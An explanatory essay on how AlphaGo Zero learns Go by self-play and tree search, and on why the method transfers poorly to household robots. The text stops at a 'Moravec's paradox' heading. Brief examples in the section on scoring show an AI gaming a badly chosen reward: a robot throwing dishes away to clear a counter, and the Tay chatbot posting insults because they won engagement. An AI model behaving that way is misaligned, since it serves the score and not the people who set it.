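# AlphaGo Zero and household robots: whether self-play carries over to physical work, and what a mind without a body can do

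## AlphaGo Zero, household robots and the question between them

AlphaGo Zero is a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced it on 18 October 2017. The strongest earlier Go programs relied on records of human games or on features hand-picked by experts. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and random moves, played only against itself, and within weeks was the strongest player in the world. People have since disagreed about how relevant this result is to robots, especially household robots that would tidy rooms and load dishwashers.

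### Go and the 2017 result

Go comes from China and is more than 2,500 years old. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, which has 361 points. Stones don't move once placed, but a player who surrounds a group of enemy stones, leaving no empty point next to it, removes it from the board. Play stops when both players pass. White gets a few extra points for having moved second, and the player with more territory wins. The rules are short, but there are about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no computer can play well by listing them all.

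The original AlphaGo learned first by imitating strong human players and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 a version of it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days of training it beat the exact version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none, under the time limits of that match. During training it rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and it came to prefer some previously unknown variants.

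For researchers, the absence of human games mattered more than the score. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, pointed out that for some problems the human knowledge needed to train a system is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who had no part in the work, said in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) that a system that imitates humans can at best become an imitation of them, and that in many complex situations it will miss new insights. Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told the BBC that the method was good enough for "some real progress on some real problems", though a long way from full AI, as Meyer reported in *Google's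 New AlphaGo Breakthrough Could Take Algorithms Where No Humans Have Gone* (2017).

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, treated the speed of the program's gain as evidence about AI in general. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, had long argued with the economist Robin Hanson over whether AI abilities would grow in sudden jumps. AlphaGo Zero discarded the Go knowledge humans had accumulated over centuries and played better without it. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is clearly not a general intelligence, but thought progress should have looked slower and more piecemeal if Hanson were right. In an exchange with Yudkowsky about Go programs on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that big single leaps are rare and that most of the value of innovation comes from many small ones.

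From the first day, some researchers doubted that AlphaGo Zero's approach would extend to other problems, including robotics. In Scientific American's *AI versus AI*, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the result very impressive but expected the approach to fail in robotics and language, where situations are more complex and goals less clear. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* reported that Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington was unsure how far it would generalise, and compared Go with a busy street full of unpredictable pedestrians. Silver and colleagues had themselves written that their approach applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and neither side can hide anything.

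Etzioni's forecast about language now needs some qualification. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, reports that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, use some of the techniques that DeepMind developed for AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, is pursuing the more ambitious hope. He left DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to reach superintelligence by the same broad kind of learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that investors valued the company at $5 billion in April 2026.

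### A stone and a wet glass

Comparing a single Go move with a small household task makes the difficulty with robots easier to see. Black puts a stone on an empty point near a corner of the board. A robot in a kitchen picks up a wet glass from the counter and stands it upside down in the top rack of a dishwasher.

The Go program receives complete information about the game. Its input shows whether each point is empty, black or white, and includes a short record of recent positions for the one rule that depends on the past, which forbids a player from simply restoring the previous position. The robot receives only camera images and perhaps some readings from its joints and fingertips. The glass is transparent, the gripper hides part of it just as the grip begins to matter, and no camera shows how slippery the film of water is.

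The two also differ in the actions they can choose. AlphaGo Zero picks from at most 361 points or passes. The robot has no list of legal moves and must decide how far and how fast to turn each joint and how hard to squeeze, then decide again a fraction of a second later. Its motors also take a moment to respond, and *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) notes that most simulated robots lack this delay.

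In Go, a stone stays where Black puts it, and any group it finishes surrounding comes off the board. Black can't be sure how White will reply, but always knows how a move will change the board. A robot gripping a glass can't be sure what its grip will do. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) explains that materials deform under pressure, friction changes with the speed of sliding, and two surfaces can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. The same squeeze might hold the glass one time and drop it the next. Predicting what the robot's camera will show is even harder. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) describes programs that struggled to predict video more than a few frames ahead, and suggests that a robot should predict only the kinds of thing that can happen, not the exact picture.

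Finally, the rules of Go determine who wins, but no such rules determine whether a robot has put the glass away successfully. The glass may be in the rack but leaning on a plate, in the right place but with a chipped rim, or perfectly placed but only after six minutes and with a puddle left on the floor. A person has to decide which of these count as success, and then find a way for a machine to measure it.

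### The vocabulary

The same terms describe both cases. A *policy* is a rule, now usually a neural network, that says which action to take in each situation. AlphaGo Zero's policy takes in a board position and gives a probability for every possible move. A kitchen robot's policy would take in camera images and give movements of the arm. A *value* is an estimate of how well things will turn out from a given situation. In Go, it is the current player's chance of winning. For the robot, it might be the chance that a glass ends up unbroken in the rack, which should drop sharply if the glass starts to slide.

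A *reward* is the numerical score that the learner tries to raise. AlphaGo Zero got +1 for a won game, −1 for a lost one, and no other score. *Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error from such a score. The program acts and receives a score, and the training procedure makes actions that led to higher scores more likely. AlphaGo Zero learned through *self-play*, in which the program plays against itself or an earlier copy of itself.

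Researchers write the aim of reinforcement learning as a single quantity, the average total reward that a policy π earns:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, E means the average over everything that chance can affect, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. AlphaGo Zero's training leaves γ out and gives a reward only at the end of the game, so a policy with a higher J wins more often. For the glass, whoever sets the rewards has to make all the awkward decisions about leaning, chipping and puddles.

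A robot that learned this way in a real kitchen would break many glasses, so engineers usually let it practise in a *simulator*, a program that computes what happens after each action. Simulated practice is safe and cheap, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time. In Go, the rules themselves serve as an exact simulator. Training AlphaGo Zero required accurate simulation of millions of games, and the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* points out that many practical problems would take too much computing power to simulate this way, or have less clear rules. A simulated kitchen is an approximation. To save computing time, its physics engine might treat a glass as perfectly rigid and let it touch the gripper at only a few points.

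The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator runs on a physical robot. In the notation above, it is J in the simulator minus J in the world. If a policy racks 95 out of 100 simulated glasses but only 60 out of 100 real ones, the gap is 35 glasses in 100. The gap arises partly because trial and error favors whatever works in the simulator, including behavior that relies on the simulator's errors. If simulated glass never slips, the policy may learn a grip too light to hold a real glass.

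Da and colleagues trace the gap to mismatches in what the robot observes, how its actions take effect, what state follows and what reward results. The glass differs from the stone on the same four points. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), careful modelling can often correct differences in a robot's shape, joint limits and calibration, but friction, contact, deformation and motor delay are harder to remove. Aljalbout and colleagues stress that a policy can still transfer well from an imperfect simulator if it tolerates the differences between simulation and reality.

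Go has almost no such gap. Perhaps the closest example is that AlphaGo Zero trained under a scoring system that gives a definite result for any final position, then played its matches under Chinese rules.

### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about AlphaGo Zero and robots tend to mix up three questions: whether the training method transfers to robots, whether intelligence needs a body to arise, and whether intelligence without a body can have physical effects. Each question needs different evidence, and answering one settles less about the others than it might seem to.

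Whether self-play carries over to household robots is an engineering question. People can answer it by training robots through self-play, or something close to it, and counting how many glasses the robots put in the rack. A low count would be evidence against self-play, but not against other ways of teaching robots, such as having them imitate recordings of people doing the task.

Whether intelligence needs a body is an older and more philosophical question. On one view, ideas such as "heavy" or "slippery" get their meaning from handling things, so a system that has never held anything can use the words without fully understanding them. On another view, text, pictures and video carry enough information about the world for a system to learn what it needs. Hassabis writes that a truly general AI "needs to understand the physical world", and presents Gemini's training on images, audio and video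 as a way to achieve this. That requirement leaves open whether a system must have a body to understand the physical world.

The question about physical effects concerns what happens once an intelligent system exists, however it came about. AlphaGo is a small example. It had no arm, so at the match in Seoul a DeepMind programmer, Aja Huang, sat across from Lee Sedol and placed stones where the program chose. The applications that Silver and Hassabis hoped for in 2017 would work similarly, since a program can propose a new material for a laboratory to make.

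One can consistently believe that self-play will never teach a robot to rack a glass and that a program without hands could design a better dishwasher. Likewise, a robot that learned to load the dishwasher flawlessly by watching people would not show that intelligence has to begin with a body.

### The argument and the reply

The argument against drawing strong conclusions about robots from AlphaGo Zero is that its method depends on exact rules, a fully visible situation, a clear winner and millions of practice games that are easy to run. Go provides these conditions and housework does not, so mastering Go through self-play is weak evidence that robots will soon manage a kitchen.

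A system that is very good at reasoning, planning and design may not need its own robot body, because it can act through designs, software, instruments and people. Such a system could therefore change a great deal in the physical world even if household robots improve slowly.

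## How AlphaGo Zero learns to play Go

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a *tree search*. The network evaluates a position in a single pass, and its estimates steer the search toward promising moves. The search looks ahead by trying out possible moves and replies in a model of the game. Training then adjusts the network so that its first estimates come closer to what the search found, and the next search starts from better estimates.

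### The network

The network receives a position as a stack of 17 grids of ones and zeros, each 19 by 19. Eight grids mark the current player's stones now and in the seven previous positions, and eight more do the same for the opponent. The last grid is all ones if Black is to move and all zeros if White is. This grid is needed because the other 16 don't show which player gets the extra points for moving second.

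These grids pass through many layers of small filters, each covering a 3-by-3 patch. The network applies each filter at every point on the board, so it can recognize a pattern anywhere after learning it in one place. The layers are grouped into blocks, and each block adds its input to its output, which makes a deep network easier to train. The version that trained for three days has 20 blocks.

At the end the network gives two outputs:

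(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position and θ is the network's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. The policy output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each of the board's 361 points and one for passing. The value output v is a number between −1 and +1, where −1 means a certain loss for the player to move and +1 a certain win. A v of 0 means an even game, and a v of 0.5 corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. The first AlphaGo used separate networks for policy and value.

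### Looking ahead

In training, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations before each move, although the network could play without them by choosing the move with the highest probability. Each simulation follows one path from the current position down a tree of possible continuations. It normally stops at the first position that the tree doesn't yet contain, rather than continuing to the end of the game.

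For every move a from a position s, the tree stores three numbers. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the network gave the move before any search. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have gone through the move so far. Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. At each position on the way down, the simulation takes the move with the highest score under this rule:

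a = argmax [ Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(s,a)) ]

"Argmax" means the move that makes the expression in brackets largest. ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant that sets how strongly the search explores. The Q term favors moves that have turned out well. The other term favors moves with a high prior from the network and few visits, so it shrinks as the search visits a move more often. The search therefore relies mostly on the network's priors at first and on the averages in Q later.

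Suppose c = 1 and the search has made 11 visits from some position. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 10 visits and a Q of 0.50. Move B has a prior of 0.1, one visit and a Q of 0.55. The other moves split the remaining 0.3, and each one's share is too small for the search to choose it next.

Score of A: 0.50 + 0.6 × √11 / 11 = 0.681

Score of B: 0.55 + 0.1 × √11 / 2 = 0.716

The next simulation therefore tries B, although the network gave A six times the probability it gave B. If the simulation returns a value of 0.30, B's average drops to 0.425 and its score to 0.540. A's score rises to 0.689 because the total number of visits has grown, so A leads again. If the simulation returns 0.80 instead, B's score rises to 0.790 and the search tries B again.

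When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The search stores p as the priors for the moves from that position. It then passes v back up the path, adding one visit to each move and updating the move's average value. The sign of v flips at every step because a good position for Black is a bad one for White. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the search scores the game by the rules instead of using the network's estimate.

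Earlier Go programs judged a position partly by playing fast, rough games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero drops these games and relies on v. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt the program in 2026, explains in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026) how the policy and v reduce the search. A game can last about 300 moves with up to 361 choices at each, so a complete tree would have about 361³⁰⁰ branches. The search spends little time on moves to which the policy gives tiny priors, so the tree is narrower. It is also shallower, because v lets the search stop long before the game ends.

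After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into search probabilities, written π:

π(a|s) ∝ N(s,a)^(1/τ)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and τ is a setting called the temperature. If 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations went through A and 400 through B, a temperature of 1 gives A a probability of 0.75 and B 0.25. At a temperature of 0.5, the counts are squared, which gives 0.9 and 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the program always plays the most visited move. Visit counts are more reliable than Q because one lucky evaluation can give a move a high average, but a move collects many visits only if it keeps doing well.

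### Self-play and retraining

During self-play, the program searches before every move. For the first 30 moves of a game, it uses a temperature of 1, which means it picks moves at random in proportion to how often the search visited them, so that games differ. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities at the current position, using 75% network and 25% noise. This gives every legal move some chance of being tried, and the search can still reject bad moves.

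When the game ends, the rules decide the winner. The program stores a record (s, π, z) for every position in the game: the position itself, the search probabilities computed there, and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training then changes the network's parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result and the predicted value. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player to move lost, the term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. If the network had predicted −0.6, the term would be 0.16.

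The middle term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. It is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities in p, each multiplied by the matching probability in π, with the sign changed. In the example with A and B, the search gave the moves 0.75 and 0.25, the network gave them 0.6 and 0.1, and the term is about 0.96. It would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. Training therefore raises the network's probabilities for A and B at the expense of all the other moves.

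In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, and c is a small constant, 0.0001, unrelated to the c in the selection rule. The term penalizes large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorize particular games.

Self-play, training and testing ran at the same time. Silver and colleagues had the best network so far play itself in rounds of 25,000 games, while other machines trained a new version on batches of 2,048 positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 batches, the new version played 400 games against the current best and took over the self-play if it won more than 55% of them.

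### Why the search makes a good teacher

A program could also learn by playing many games and copying the winner's moves, but this is slow. In Jang's example, two almost identical players play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 to 49 because of a single better move in one game. The result doesn't show which move mattered, so a learner that copies the winner copies thousands of moves, only one of which teaches it anything useful.

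AlphaGo Zero's search gives the network a separate training target for every position, in lost games as well as won ones. Even if the player was already losing, the search has compared the available moves and usually found a better distribution over them than the network's initial one. Jang compares the search to the expert in DAgger, a method for training robots in which an expert supplies the right action for situations that the learner's own actions have led to.

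The target also contains more information than the best move alone. From probabilities of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, the network can learn that B is a serious alternative. Once the network can produce those probabilities directly, the next 1,600 simulations can start where the previous ones ended.

### What anchors the values, and when search makes play worse

Most of the values in the search tree are the network's own estimates, so training could in principle reinforce the network's mistakes. The final result z prevents this because it comes from the rules of Go. At the start of training, the policy is close to random and gives the search little guidance. Positions near the end of a game are the easiest to learn because the result is almost settled. Once the network values those positions correctly, searches that reach them return better estimates, and the network gradually learns to judge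 earlier positions, including those in the middle of the game, where it is hardest to tell who is ahead.

However, each game supplies only one noisy win or loss, as Wu (2019) points out in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. Every position in the game gets that label, including good positions from which a player went on to lose. These errors average out only over a very large number of games.

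Search is not guaranteed to improve on the network's first choice. Jang gives the example of a program that resigns whenever it is losing. Finished positions gradually disappear from its training data, and the network forgets how to evaluate them. The search then passes these wrong values back up the tree, which can make it reject a good move that the policy had already found. Jang's remedy is to forbid resignation in about 10% of games. Silver and colleagues did this, mainly to check that fewer than 5% of the resigned games were winnable.

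With too few simulations, the visit counts depend heavily on chance. Wu adds that a short search seldom moves far from the priors, so the policy has little to learn from it.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) argue in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that averaging the network's values over many positions tends to cancel out small errors. Conventional chess programs instead assume the best reply at every step, so the largest single error can carry through to their evaluation of the current position. Averaging helps only if the errors vary in direction. If the network consistently overrates or underrates a whole type of position, a larger search mostly repeats the mistake. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) shows that such programs have weaknesses an opponent can exploit, using opponents trained specifically to defeat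 KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

### The two training runs

The three-day run produced 4.9 million games, with about 0.4 seconds of search per move. Playing them one after another would take more than 12 years if each game lasted 200 moves, so the run depended on playing many games at once. The network trained on 700,000 batches.

After three hours the program played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. By 19 hours it handled territory, influence and the survival of groups. It surpassed AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, after 36 hours, and beat it 100–0 in a match after 72. Human beginners learn early about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues.

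A second training run also started from random play, using a network of 40 blocks. It lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament at five seconds per move and computed Elo ratings. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning.

| Player | Hardware in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
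| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network with no search | not given | 3,055 |

In a separate match with two hours per player, AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. This is close to the result predicted by its 327-point rating lead, which is about 87 wins in 100.

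The bottom row shows how much the network had learned from the search. Without looking ahead, it played nearly as well as the 2015 program did with a full search on 176 GPUs. Adding search still raised its rating by more than 2,100 Elo points. The method relies heavily on both the network and the search, so it would work much less well on a task that allows only one of them.

### Which ingredients mattered

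To test the value of human games, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves from an online Go server. This network played better at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger, even though it remained worse at predicting professionals' moves. The self-taught network matched 49% of those moves after its three-day run, compared with 54% for the network trained on human games.

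The network's design also mattered. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of self-play games. Adding each block's input back to its output raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points. Combining policy and value in one network raised it by around another 600, even though it made the move predictions slightly less accurate. They attribute the second gain partly to faster computation, but mainly to training on both tasks, which pushes the network toward an internal description of the board that is useful for each.

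These gains make the 100–0 score harder to interpret. AlphaGo Lee may have lost largely because of its older design, with two separate networks, rather than because it learned from human games. Master is a better comparison because it had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used handcrafted features. AlphaGo Zero's win over Master suggests that human games were unnecessary in Go, and perhaps a slight handicap, though the advantage of doing without them was much smaller than 100–0 implies.

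### Chess and shogi

In December 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of the program that also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. These games suit the network less well than Go does. A queen can cross the whole board in one move, pawns move only forward, and the policy has to cover 4,672 possible moves in chess and 11,259 in shogi.

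AlphaZero's algorithm differs only slightly from AlphaGo Zero's. It allows for draws by predicting the expected result, with 0 for a draw. AlphaGo Zero turned each position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't change the meaning of a Go position. AlphaZero omits this step because chess and shogi lack the symmetry. It also updates a single network continuously, without the 400-game test, and uses 800 simulations per move in training. Almost all its settings are the same for the three games.

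Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full evaluation a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 newer ones to train the networks. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a world-champion program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. That version of AlphaGo Zero had trained for 700,000 steps and was weaker than the one from the 40-day run.

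AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, but it still beat Stockfish with only a tenth of the thinking time. A good policy and value can evidently replace a lot of brute-force calculation.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that one design could be both general and strong. The training method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, and the chess network can't play shogi. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) suggested that the approach might work for any game of perfect information, and acknowledged that AI systems often failed when a task changed even slightly.

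### What a strong Go program costs today

Training a program to this level now takes much less computation. The best-documented example is KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street. Like AlphaGo Zero, it starts from random play and uses no human games. Its main run produced 4.2 million games in 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. By the end it was stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's recreation of AlphaZero, which had needed about 74 GPU-years.

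One of Wu's improvements deals with a conflict in training the network. Learning the value takes many finished games, which favors short searches, while learning the policy takes long searches. KataGo therefore runs a full search on only a quarter of its moves, learns from those, and plays the others quickly to finish the game.

KataGo also gives its network more detailed feedback by training it to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership prediction helps show where the error was, which the result alone would not. When Wu removed these predictions in shorter test runs, training took 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Without a few inputs and shortcuts specific to Go, it took 1.55 times as long. AlphaZero had shown that such knowledge was unnecessary, but using it still saved a lot of computing.

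Not all of these savings carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) treats KataGo as its closest practical model, but notes that the best way to divide computing between finishing games and searching positions may differ between Go and chess. Even in Go, reaching the greatest possible strength still takes a lot of computing. By 2022, KataGo's latest networks had used more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, about 30 times as much as the original run.

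Jang's rebuild cost far less. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that exploratory work took about $4,000 of donated computing and the final run about $3,000. AI coding tools helped make this possible. Jang's *AutoGo* describes a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude runs the experiments while a person comments on the results. The best model won 77% of its games against the latest stable release of KataGo.

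But this program learned by training against KataGo's published models, and in May 2026 Jang was still checking whether the cheap version could also start from random play. Training against one opponent also tends to make a program especially good at beating that opponent, so the 77% may overstate its general strength. The first team to reach a result has no strong program to practise against, and Jang expects it to spend much more than later teams. The $3,000 run is therefore better evidence of the cost of catching up in Go than of the cost of mastering a new task by self-play.

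### What the program was given

AlphaGo Zero began without human games, but its designers gave it other help. They matched the network's input to the grid of the board, built the board's symmetries into the program, and tuned the search settings automatically using a network from a preliminary run. They left out traditional Go advice, even the standard rule against filling the empty points that keep one's own stones alive.

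The method also relied on four things that Go supplies completely and a home mostly doesn't:

- Exact rules. The search could look any number of moves ahead without error. DeepMind's later program MuZero searched with a learned model, a network trained to predict what follows an action, in place of the rules.
- Legal moves. The program had a complete list of these in every position.
- Scoring. Every game had a definite winner, even if it reached the limit of 722 moves and stopped there. Human players sometimes have to agree on which stones are dead.
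- Free resets. Each game began from an empty board at no cost. Within a game, the search could return to the same position 1,600 times in 0.4 seconds, try something different each time, and leave the real board untouched.

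## The argument that the method does not carry over to housework

Within about a year of AlphaGo Zero's first matches, several researchers had argued that the program showed how much self-play can achieve when a task has the right properties, as Go does, and that most real-world tasks, including housework, have few of them.

Andrey Kurenkov, then a graduate student at Stanford, gave a long list of these properties in The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (2018). Go is deterministic, discrete, static, fully observable, fully known, single-agent, episodic, and easy to simulate and score. "Static" means that the board doesn't change while a player thinks, and "episodic" means that each game is separate from the last. "Single-agent" is an odd term for a two-player game, though in self-play one program controls both sides. Kurenkov calls Go "the hardest easy problem" because,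 in his view, the only difficult thing about it is the huge number of possible moves.

Alex Irpan (2018), who worked on reinforcement learning at Google, collected cases in which reinforcement learning with neural networks had clearly worked and looked for what they had in common. Usually the program could generate almost unlimited experience, and often the researchers had simplified the problem. Many used self-play or had a reward that the program couldn't game. Irpan didn't think any of these features was necessary, but he thought a task with more of them was easier to learn.

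Irpan's caution was sensible, because self-play worked for the video game Dota 2 even though, by Kurenkov's own count, the game lacks five of the nine properties on his list: it is not discrete, static, fully observable, single-agent or episodic. One version of Kurenkov's essay, *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI*, described the game as "far beyond our grasp right now". The version in The Gradient reports that OpenAI's programs had beaten a team of human players after thousands of years' worth of simulated play. Dota 2 is still easy to simulate and has a clear winner, and the programs played through a software interface, so they had no need to see or to control a body. This suggests that a clear score and an accurate simulator that is easy to run matter more than the rest of the list.

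### What a kitchen offers instead

AlphaGo Zero's search depends on knowing the rules exactly. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley working on robot arms, said that all the famous results came from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". She said that a simulator can teach an arm the basic physics but misses the details of contact between surfaces, so a task like screwing on a bottle cap also takes real-world experience. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the magazine that there is a "huge difference" between a perfect model of an environment and a learned estimate of it, especially when reality is complex. A kitchen also has rules that no physics engine contains, such as which glasses are too delicate for the dishwasher, and these are usually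 unwritten.

The position on a Go board also stays the same while a player thinks. A glass that slips off a counter 90 centimeters high hits the floor in about 0.43 seconds. AlphaGo Zero searched for roughly that long before each move in training, so a robot that did the same before reacting would be too late to catch the glass.

A full view of the situation may matter less than it seems. Poker players can't see each other's cards, yet in January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of play. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned by playing against itself, though Irpan notes that it used a different method from deep reinforcement learning. But a robot opening a cupboard has no complete list of what it might find, as a poker program has with a deck of 52 cards.

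In *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, robotics researcher Gregory Stein argues that a robot must choose from a nearly infinite set of actions at every instant, and that more computing power alone won't solve this problem. Dividing the movements into steps still leaves far too many actions. An arm with seven joints and 11 settings for each has 11⁷, or about 19.5 million, possible actions at a time, compared with 362 in Go.

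Stein proposes searching over larger actions. Someone who hears a fire alarm thinks about the door, the hall and the stairs, without planning which foot to move first. Stein and colleagues applied this idea to a simulated robot looking for a goal in an unfamiliar university building. Exploring past a boundary between mapped and unmapped space counts as one move. The move either leads to the goal or doesn't, and the robot uses a learned estimate of the chance that it will. With so few moves and outcomes, a tree search similar to AlphaZero's becomes practical. The robot reached its goal much faster because it could predict that most offices were dead ends. But Stein acknowledges that these moves would be useless for cleaning dishes, and that how a machine could find suitable moves by itself is still an open question.

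Go games are also short and separate. A robot that works on the dishes for five minutes and adjusts its movements ten times a second makes 3,000 decisions, compared with about 200 moves in a game of Go. If a glass is chipped, any of those decisions might be the cause. Irpan notes that learning is easier when consequences follow quickly. In housework, some consequences take days to appear, such as rust on a pan that the robot put away wet.

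A household robot also needs a score, and a poorly chosen one can reward the wrong behavior. A robot rewarded for a clear counter, for example, could throw the dirty dishes away. Pedro Domingos, who told Quanta Magazine that "games are a very, very unusual thing", considers writing a good goal one of the skills that distinguish great machine-learning researchers. His cautionary example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to engage people. Tay posted racist insults because they produced the most engagement, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day.

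Even a perfect measure of success is of little use if the robot never succeeds. When two random players finish a game of Go, one of them wins, so AlphaGo Zero had a success to learn from in its first game. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* gives the contrasting example of a robot that has to hammer in a nail. Acting at random, it might fail millions of times in a row, and reinforcement learning would have nothing to reinforce. Developers can award points for touching the hammer, then for lifting it, and so on, but designing these rewards takes a lot of work, and they don't transfer well to other tasks.

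Self-play also keeps the task at the right difficulty as the program improves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, told Quanta Magazine that "anytime you discover a small thing, your opponent immediately uses it against you". Dirty plates don't get harder to clean as a robot improves, so someone has to find harder ones for it.

### What practice on real robots would take

How much a robot would lose without Go's free resets depends on whether it needs them between attempts or within one. Suppose a household task took as many practice runs as AlphaGo Zero's three-day training, and each run lasted five minutes:

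4.9 million × 5 minutes = 24.5 million minutes ≈ 47 years

One robot working day and night would need 47 years, and 1,000 robots would need 17 days. If a person took a minute to reset the kitchen after each run, that would add about nine years of labor, or a little over three days for each of the 1,000 robots. If one run in 100 broke a glass, 49,000 glasses would be broken. All this would be very expensive but physically possible.

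The training could take longer than estimated. Irpan describes ten attempts to train a program to balance a simulated pendulum, identical except for their random starting numbers. Three failed, and by the standards of the field this counted as a working method. Running the whole robot program five times to allow for failed runs would take 233 robot-years, or 85 days for the 1,000 robots. The training could also take less time, since nobody has shown that racking glasses takes as much practice as mastering Go.

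Tree search needs far more trials. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 look-aheads before each of roughly 200 moves in a game:

4.9 million × 200 × 1,600 ≈ 1.6 trillion

If a robot physically carried out each look-ahead in one second, all of them would take about 50,000 years. That figure may be too high, because the lecture notes *AlphaGo*, from the Professur für Künstliche Intelligenz, give an average game length of 150 moves, which would reduce the total to 1.2 trillion look-aheads and about 37,000 years.

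A million robots could run 50,000 years of one-second trials in 18 days, so the number of trials alone doesn't make this impossible. But all 1,600 look-aheads for a move must start from the same scene. After squeezing the glass a little harder to see what happens, the robot would need the same glass back in the same grip, with the same film of water on it. Nobody could restore a broken glass, and even with an intact one, a person could set up only a similar scene. At a minute each, 1.6 trillion resets would take about three million years of labor. One second per look-ahead is also an underestimate, since the robot would have to repeat all the earlier steps each time it tested a later one.

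Trial and error on real robots is expensive but possible. AlphaGo Zero's kind of search is physically impossible on real objects, because they can't be restored exactly to an earlier state. The search has to run in a simulator or a learned model, where the computer can restore a scene by copying numbers. Otherwise the robot has to learn without search, which gave the Go network a training target for every position.

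### Moravec's paradox

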